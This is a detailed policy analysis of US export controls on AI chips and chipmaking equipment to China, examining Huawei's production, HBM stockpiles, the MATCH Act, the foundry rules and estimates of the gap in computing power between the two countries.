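The United States restricts China's ability to make AI chips as well as to buy them, and most changes to those restrictions since January 2025 have tightened them. Huawei still shipped more AI chips in 2025 than in 2024, because it had stockpiled foreign processors and memory before the rules stopped it. Production uses up those stocks, so rules already in place in January 2025 probably held back Chinese chipmakers more in 2026 than they did at the time.

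### How an AI chip is made

Engineers first design the chip with software that arranges tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. American companies lead in this software. Chinese competitors have adopted a new approach that Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that analysts doubt American dominance will be easy to break.

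A factory, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In lithography, a machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition machines add new films. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, inspecting the wafer as it goes, and then cuts it into pieces called dies.

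The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints very fine patterns in one pass. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. A fab that has only DUV machines can still make chips of the 7-nanometre generation by printing a single layer in several passes, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect. Most leading AI chips are of that generation or a more advanced one.

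Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately, by stacking memory dies and running vertical wires through them. A factory then joins the processor dies to the HBM stacks in the last step, called packaging.

| Step | Leading suppliers outside China | Main restrictions on China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | The US restricts software for the newest type of transistor, and sales to listed companies |
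| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | The Netherlands blocks EUV machines and requires licences for the better DUV ones; the US and Japan control similar machines |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | All three countries control selected advanced machines; the US also restricts sales to particular fabs |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | The US restricts the memory itself and some machines for making it |
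| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | The US presumes that an advanced chip needs a licence unless its designer or packager qualifies for an exception |

### Gaps in the equipment controls

BIS requires licences to ship a short list of the most advanced machines anywhere in China. It restricts a much wider range of equipment only for certain buyers, such as companies on the Entity List and fabs that make advanced chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis study, showed how easily Chinese companies could get around the restrictions on buyers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had two buildings joined by an automatic overhead track that could carry wafers. One building was on the Entity List, but the other could import advanced equipment because it officially made only older kinds of chip.

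Huawei was building a network of fabs in a similar way. One unlisted company linked to Huawei was building a factory across the street from a listed one. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

American toolmakers could also get around the rules. Lam Research could not send a certain etching chamber to China from the United States, but could send it from its factory in Malaysia as long as no Americans took part. BIS addressed this route in December 2024 by applying the foreign direct product rule to more equipment made abroad. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) summarise this and other changes in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. BIS also created eight new categories of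 controlled items, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. It allowed limited sales to less advanced Chinese fabs under a licence exception described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The biggest gap in the equipment controls in January 2025 was in the rules of America's allies. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules and relies on their governments to adopt matching ones. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the matching rules often came six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching controls on re-exports, so a machine could reach China through a third country. China could still buy ASML's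 NXT:1980, a DUV machine good enough to make 7-nanometre chips, for some SMIC sites.

### Changes to the equipment rules in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch government required licences for more measuring and inspection machines from April 2025. In May the United States told the main suppliers of design software to stop selling to China without a licence, but it lifted the order in July as part of a trade deal. Washington could impose this order, like the H20 licence requirement, by letter and trade it away within weeks.

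The controls also affect two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, which make ordinary memory chips in China. BIS had let their plants import American equipment without individual licences under its "validated end user" programme, but in August 2025 it announced that it would end this arrangement after 120 days. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. Shortly before the deadline, it gave both companies licences for 2026. The plants could therefore continue much as before, but BIS can now refuse to renew the licences.

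The suspension of the affiliates rule matters because unlisted Chinese companies can buy many chipmaking machines without a licence. The rule might have covered parts of Huawei's network, but it would not have stopped purchases by a company friendly to Huawei with a different owner. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the number of shell companies around Huawei was still growing.

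### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon close the gap between American and allied rules. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the bill would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allied countries had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from those countries.

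On 8 December, it was still unclear whether Congress would pass the act in 2026. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027. But the negotiated defence bill released that night included the act. If Trump signs the bill in mid-December and the 150 days start then, allies would have until about mid-May 2027.

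The MATCH Act would cover ASML's older machines as well as its newest, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). ASML sold 279 DUV machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025, and China accounts for about a fifth of its sales. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

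The bill's servicing provisions may have more effect than its sales provisions. A ban on new machines stops a fab from expanding but leaves it with the machines it has. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, which Chinese companies cannot easily supply. In 2024 Patel and colleagues judged that if the US cut off everything with any American content, including service, existing Chinese fabs would be badly handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. They also warned of serious diplomatic damage.

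Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections to the US bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. The complaint about sovereignty is reasonable, but the claim about leakage is hard to accept when Chinese fabs could lawfully buy machines in Europe that American companies could not sell them. On 9 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington for what ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) called a last attempt to stop the bill.

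### Chinese designs made in foreign factories

Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make chips that other companies design, so a Chinese company can have its chips made abroad instead of in China. Foundries need a licence to make powerful AI chips for Chinese customers, but they can't always tell what a design is for or who is behind the order. Huawei exploited this by ordering through intermediaries. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of the controls.

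BIS responded in January 2025 with a foundry rule, which requires foundries to presume that any advanced processor, roughly of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome that presumption. A designer approved or authorised by BIS could attest that the chip was under the performance limits. Otherwise the foundry, or an approved packaging company, could attest that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a concern (generally fewer than 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100).

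The November 2026 rule that restricts remote access also narrows these exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and says this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent also counts. A Chinese company therefore cannot regain the exception by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says the rule targets Chinese companies that obtain advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and reports worries that South Korean foundries and packagers will lose business.

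TSMC immediately halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers get licences, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips if the design uses neither HBM nor advanced packaging. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect.

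Samsung paused some shipments too. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a Financial Times report that names ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung's customers, though it is unclear how many of their chips are affected. Baidu has BIS's approval to buy 43,000 American chips, but now needs a separate licence before Samsung can make some of Baidu's own chips. This would make sense if BIS wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, though it has not given that as its reason.

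The change comes as Chinese technology companies put more effort into designing their own chips. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a shift from general-purpose GPUs to custom chips, and *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) reports that leading model developers are joining in. Several specialist designers hurried to reassure investors after the rule appeared. *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Biren said it had replaced foreign components and services, while Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame pointed to their Chinese partners. Even if these claims are true, all of these companies need a foundry, and those that leave TSMC and Samsung will compete with Huawei for space in the same few Chinese fabs.

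Phone chips could further crowd SMIC's production lines. Until November, TSMC could make advanced phone processors for Xiaomi and Oppo, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that this left SMIC free to make more AI chips. The new rule also covers some phone chips. An industry source quoted by 박 expects Washington to license them, but after delays that could disrupt production. If BIS refused or delayed the licenses, Chinese phone makers would turn to SMIC, leaving it less capacity for AI chips.

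### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. In September 2025 the company announced the Ascend 950 series, which has two versions with different memory. The table gives published specifications, not measured performance.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the B200's TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
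|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 35% | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 22% | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 22% | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 44% | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 100% | 180 | 8.0 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C, but it can calculate in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats now common for running AI models, which reduces the memory the models need. Neither version matches the H200, which Nvidia first shipped in 2024. Nvidia has announced a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, the generation after the B200's.

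Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. By the TPP figures above, Huawei's system has about 1.8 times the processing power with more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses roughly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the larger problem for Huawei is making that many chips.

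Software is another weakness. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model, and that most of its answers to users still came from Western hardware. Huawei has since made progress with inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is good evidence that the chips work in a large commercial service, but weaker evidence about training, which needs many chips to run together for months without errors.

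### Processors from TSMC and SMIC

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be the 910C. If the other chips are counted as half as powerful as the 910C, the 2025 total is about 570,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China that year. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues consider that number far too low, partly because of the dies Huawei got from TSMC.

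Because of those dies, Huawei's shipments are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce. If each 910C contains two dies and each older chip one, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies, and it had obtained 2.9 million from TSMC alone. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but in principle Huawei could have filled every order in those years with dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about June 2026.

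SMIC should be able to replace them. The same study conservatively estimates its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size reported for the Ascend. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of dies that work, had reached almost 40 per cent, double that of a year before. At a 40 per cent yield, each wafer gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 of the 910C, which uses two dies per chip. If SMIC used a fifth of its 45,000 monthly wafers for these chips, it could supply dies for about 1.7 million a year, more than double Huawei's total for 2025.

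This is an achievement for an industry that can't buy EUV machines, and it weakens the case that lithography controls alone can keep China from making AI chips in quantity. But the controls have kept Chinese fabs behind. SMIC began shipping this generation of chips in volume about five years after TSMC, and catching up without EUV is hard because each newer generation needs more passes with DUV machines.

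### High-bandwidth memory

Memory was probably the tighter limit in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate China had acquired 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. About 7 million of these arrived in a single month. BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped as much as it could in between. Some HBM kept arriving after that, attached to non-working chips whose only purpose was to get the memory past the controls. The researchers think this particular trade stopped after they exposed it.

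A 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT, China's main HBM maker. They forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory. If they were right, the HBM shortage cut Huawei's potential output by about 95 per cent.

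The date when the stockpile would run out is doubtful. If the older Ascend chips use four stacks each, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 needed about 8 million stacks, leaving 5 million of the 13 million. Other Chinese designers such as Cambricon will have used some of those, and packaging mistakes will have ruined others, but the rest could have been enough for up to 600,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Ten days after the study appeared, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would use HBM of its own design. The first version has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory, as one would expect from a company that cannot get the best HBM but has found an adequate substitute.

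The forecast for 2026 was therefore probably too pessimistic about Huawei, as DeepSeek's use of the 950 also suggests. But Chinese chips remained scarce. Li wrote in July 2026 that limited capacity and software problems still held Huawei back, and the high price of H200 servers that autumn also suggested a shortage. While the shortage lasts, H200s will mostly add to China's total chip supply rather than displace Huawei's chips.

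China's requests during the 2025 trade talks support the view that memory is the main constraint. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

CXMT could remove this limit within a few years. It made roughly 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, and by converting less than half of that capacity it could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. It stockpiled machines in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but BIS left it off. In September 2025 it could still buy equipment for HBM's vertical wiring from Japanese suppliers. The effect of the HBM controls therefore depends on the equipment controls, and the MATCH Act's provisions on allies may matter more for CXMT than for SMIC.

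### The argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that they help China in the long run. They start from the claim that Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia chips if they could, which is almost certainly true. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market, and the prices of smuggled chips show that many customers there still prefer Nvidia's.

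Companies without access to Nvidia's chips have turned to Chinese ones, though some smuggled or rented American chips instead. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to about half, but he has a commercial interest in showing that the controls hurt Nvidia. Huawei's estimated shipments grew by 59 per cent that year. Demand is reaching smaller companies too. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) cites analysts who expected ByteDance's spending to benefit second-tier designers such as Iluvatar CoreX. Part of the shift is due to Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips.

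Critics also argue that the new customers' money and experience improve Chinese chips. DeepSeek's work with the Ascend 950 is the best example, since a demanding customer helps Huawei find faults in its hardware and software. But extra revenue cannot quickly give Huawei what it lacks most, because it still needs memory, and memory makers need machines that they may not be allowed to import. Chip controls increase demand for Chinese products, but equipment controls limit how many China can make, so the critics' argument is much stronger against chip controls alone than against both together.

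China's industrial policy before 2022 counts against the last claim, that it would not have made the same effort without the controls. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home within ten years. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 the same year. The third fund, set up in 2024 after the October 2022 controls, had 344 billion yuan, 69 per cent more than the second.

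Those figures fit a long-standing policy that the controls may have strengthened somewhat. Huawei's spending on fabs is better evidence for the critics, because it rose from almost nothing to billions of dollars a year just after the controls began. But the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the general controls, so Huawei had reason to build its own factories even without the general controls. The restrictions very likely made its effort larger and more urgent, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that China now has more computing power than it would have had without them.

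### The argument for keeping China dependent

Supporters of H200 sales use this reasoning to argue for keeping China dependent on American chips. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving those programs to Huawei chips is slow and expensive. While China depends on American chips, the United States earns the profits and could threaten to cut off the supply.

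Switching away from American chips is difficult, as the delay to DeepSeek's model shows. But the argument holds only if Beijing allows the imports, and Beijing has limited them largely to avoid such dependence. DeepSeek's progress with the Ascend also suggests that switching becomes easier once a large customer has done the work.

Selling China chipmaking equipment speeds up its self-sufficiency more directly than refusing to sell it chips does. A Chinese company that buys an etching machine can use it to make chips for years, while one that buys an H200 needs another American chip when it wants to expand. Patel and colleagues described in 2024 how Chinese fabs also put domestic machines next to Western ones and ran the same experiments on both, to bring the domestic ones up to standard. Someone who favours chip sales in order to keep China dependent should therefore want strict controls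 on equipment, and in 2026 American policy was moving towards combining chip sales with such controls.

### Evidence from companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar suppliers whose customers did not, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market after an announcement of controls, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in all. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

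The study also found that affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including ones that faced no controls. This supports the claim that restrictions push American companies out of China further than the rules require. It found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. The study measures harm to American companies, so it doesn't show whether Chinese companies became more capable as a result.

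Makers of chipmaking equipment seem to have done much better. Patel and colleagues found that the two years after October 2022 were among the best American toolmakers had ever had, with near-record sales and higher profit margins, mainly because of China. Applied Materials estimated that the rules kept it out of more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market, but it still grew. These results are consistent with the New York Fed study, because Chinese companies were buying ahead of controls they expected, and the toolmakers might have grown even faster without restrictions. This evidence has no comparison group, so although it can show that the controls did not ruin the toolmakers, it cannot show how much the controls cost them.

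Japanese suppliers are a rough comparison, because they often went months without facing a matching rule. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that many of them earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China, and that they charged extra for rushed orders while their American competitors could not sell. This fits the American companies' complaint that when one country imposes controls alone, its allies' companies gain the business. It supports the MATCH Act as much as it supports looser rules.

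Yicai Global reports that shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell after the November 2026 foundry rule was announced, and that the first three reached their lowest prices since listing. All four design chips and rely on other companies to make them, and the falls suggest that investors did not expect the loss of foreign foundries to make these designers stronger soon. An analyst told the newspaper that the same restrictions could help Chinese foundries and equipment makers, so the effect on Chinese chipmaking as a whole could differ from the effect on chip designers.

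## China's computing power and its AI models

China's stock of AI chips, including smuggled ones, roughly doubled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In late 2026 the United States had about seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. The best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones, and that lag seems to have grown during the autumn. A shortage of chips probably contributed, but the lag is a poor measure of the export controls' effect, because Chinese developers can improve their models in ways that need few extra chips.

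### Adding up the chips

The most complete public count of China's AI computing power is ChinaTalk's, from spring 2026. Its analyst listed the AI chips known to have been sold in China, converted them to H100-equivalents, and used simulations to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips.

*中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports a later forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if the trend before BIS's November rule continued. The institute estimated that Chinese companies rented 24 per cent of their computing power abroad and that smuggled chips supplied 22 per cent. The last column of the table applies those shares to the forecast.

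| Source | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 90% range | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | – |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | – |
| Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips | 1.4 million | – | 2.5 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 1.0 million |
| **All chips in China** | **1.8 million** | – | **3.5 million** |
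| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| **Everything Chinese companies can use** | **2.8 million** | 1.8–4.8 million | **4.6 million** |

In ChinaTalk's count, Chinese designers supplied half of the computing power inside China, and Huawei accounted for 78 per cent of that half. Many of Huawei's chips contain dies from TSMC, so not all of this supply is Chinese-made. H20s made up almost half of the legal imports. The H200 licences have added very little so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, about 2 per cent of the 1.8 million.

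The two estimates come from different researchers, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of growth, but Chinese output did rise quickly. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The additional 257,000 chips are equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's figures are therefore best read as a count for about the end of 2025.

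The headline of 정's article gives 46 per cent as the share of China's computing power that depends on Nvidia. The true share must be higher, because that figure includes only smuggled and rented chips, not the H20s and other Nvidia products that China bought legally.

### Double counting and other errors

Rented capacity is the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk's analyst started with known projects, the largest being a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The analyst doubted that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel to China and back. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the developer's distance matters little. Chinese limits on sending user data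 abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader commented under the article.

The same chips can also be counted in both the smuggled and the rented rows. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for example, includes some of the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. If Nvidia is right, they never reached China, and any that Chinese companies used should be counted as rented. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

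Comparisons with the United States can also count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. Anyone who adds chips rented from American cloud companies to China's total therefore has to subtract them from the American total.

Other methods give similar totals. A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts worked separately, but the second admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is partly luck. The reader who raised the data limits also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to calculations on 16-bit numbers, which is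 close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI assumes, as a rule of thumb, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. On that basis, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, which would explain part of the difference.

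### The gap with the United States

Epoch AI puts the world's total AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of this, or about 14 million, at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million, more than the total available to Chinese companies.

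The size of the gap depends on which chips are counted as China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent of the world total, excluding smuggled and rented chips, so the five American companies had about 13 times as much. Including smuggled chips and smaller Chinese brands, as ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million does, lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1, and adding rented capacity lowers it to about 5 to 1. All three ratios understate the American total because other US companies also own chips.

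Two estimates from autumn 2026 fall within this range. Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay for the Hoover Institution.

By a rough estimate from the same sources, China had about 825,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, so the stock inside the country grew by a factor of 2.2 that year. China had bought about 415,000 of these legally, since the only large legal purchases after that date were the last few months of H20s. Smugglers had brought in about 140,000. Huawei shipped about 170,000 in 2024, assuming nearly all of its chips were the older 910B. Other Chinese designers added about 100,000, assuming they had sold half of their chips by January 2025.

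The world's stock of AI computing power grew faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that it has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, China would have needed 2.7 million H100-equivalents inside the country at the end of 2025 to keep its share. Smuggling would have had to bring in almost 1.4 million by then to make up the difference, slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's range.

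Renting computing power abroad may have let Chinese companies keep up with growth worldwide. The computing power they could use grew by a factor of 3.4, about as fast as the world's, if they rented almost nothing abroad in January 2025, but by a factor of only 2.5 if they already rented 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 targets these foreign rentals.

China's share of the world's AI computing power probably fell in 2026. If the world total kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The 4.6 million forecast for China would be 7 per cent of that, down from 14 per cent a year earlier.

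The export controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies also spend far more. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. But the controls may account for some of that difference, since Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

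### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That was about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat the building could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They assumed that Huawei had filled those buildings with the chips it was selling four months earlier. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, the top of which is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

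On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which makes Horinger about 5.5 per cent as large. The estimate had risen within a month by about four times Horinger's total capacity.

The Horinger site has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. That was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

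According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Horinger started up in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 in late December 2026. Only one building beyond that was under construction in August, and Epoch AI does not expect it to open until early 2028.

The 7 per cent matters more for the largest training runs than for serving users, which a company can do from many smaller data centres. Huawei may also have chosen to build several medium-sized sites. But China as a whole is short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A site the size of Colossus 2 would need more 910C chips than Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

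### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by taking the best Chinese model's score on a test and finding when an American model first reached it. The result depends on the test. Developers can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the best models than it is on unfamiliar work. A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in ability, because six months represents more progress when models are improving faster.

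In November 2026, Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Brookings says the best Chinese models trail by several months or more in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

China's lag behind the US in AI seems to have shrunk until about the middle of 2026 and then grown. In April, Stanford University researchers concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Their conclusion covered research output and citations as well as model performance, so it can't be converted into a lag in months. In late November, the technology writer Michael Parekh wrote in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) that the US lead had grown to nine months,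 from three to six. These are mostly commentators' summaries, and a change of three months is small compared with the disagreement between them.

Chinese models already lagged when BIS issued the November rule on renting chips, so the rule can't explain that lag. Developers had trained the models available that month on chips they obtained earlier. If losing rented chips slows developers down, the effect should appear in the models they release in 2027.

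### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese companies have become more open about their lack of chips. *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) described technology leaders in China lowering expectations that the country would overtake the United States.

By November, according to 정, the developer Z.ai was having difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost access to computing power abroad, because Chinese chips could not replace it. The rule had barely taken effect when Moonshot made this prediction, and the company has an interest in persuading both governments to let it have more chips. It also has a reason not to exaggerate, since investors and customers may leave a company that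 expects to fall behind.

The supply of new chips to rent was already shrinking. 정 reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

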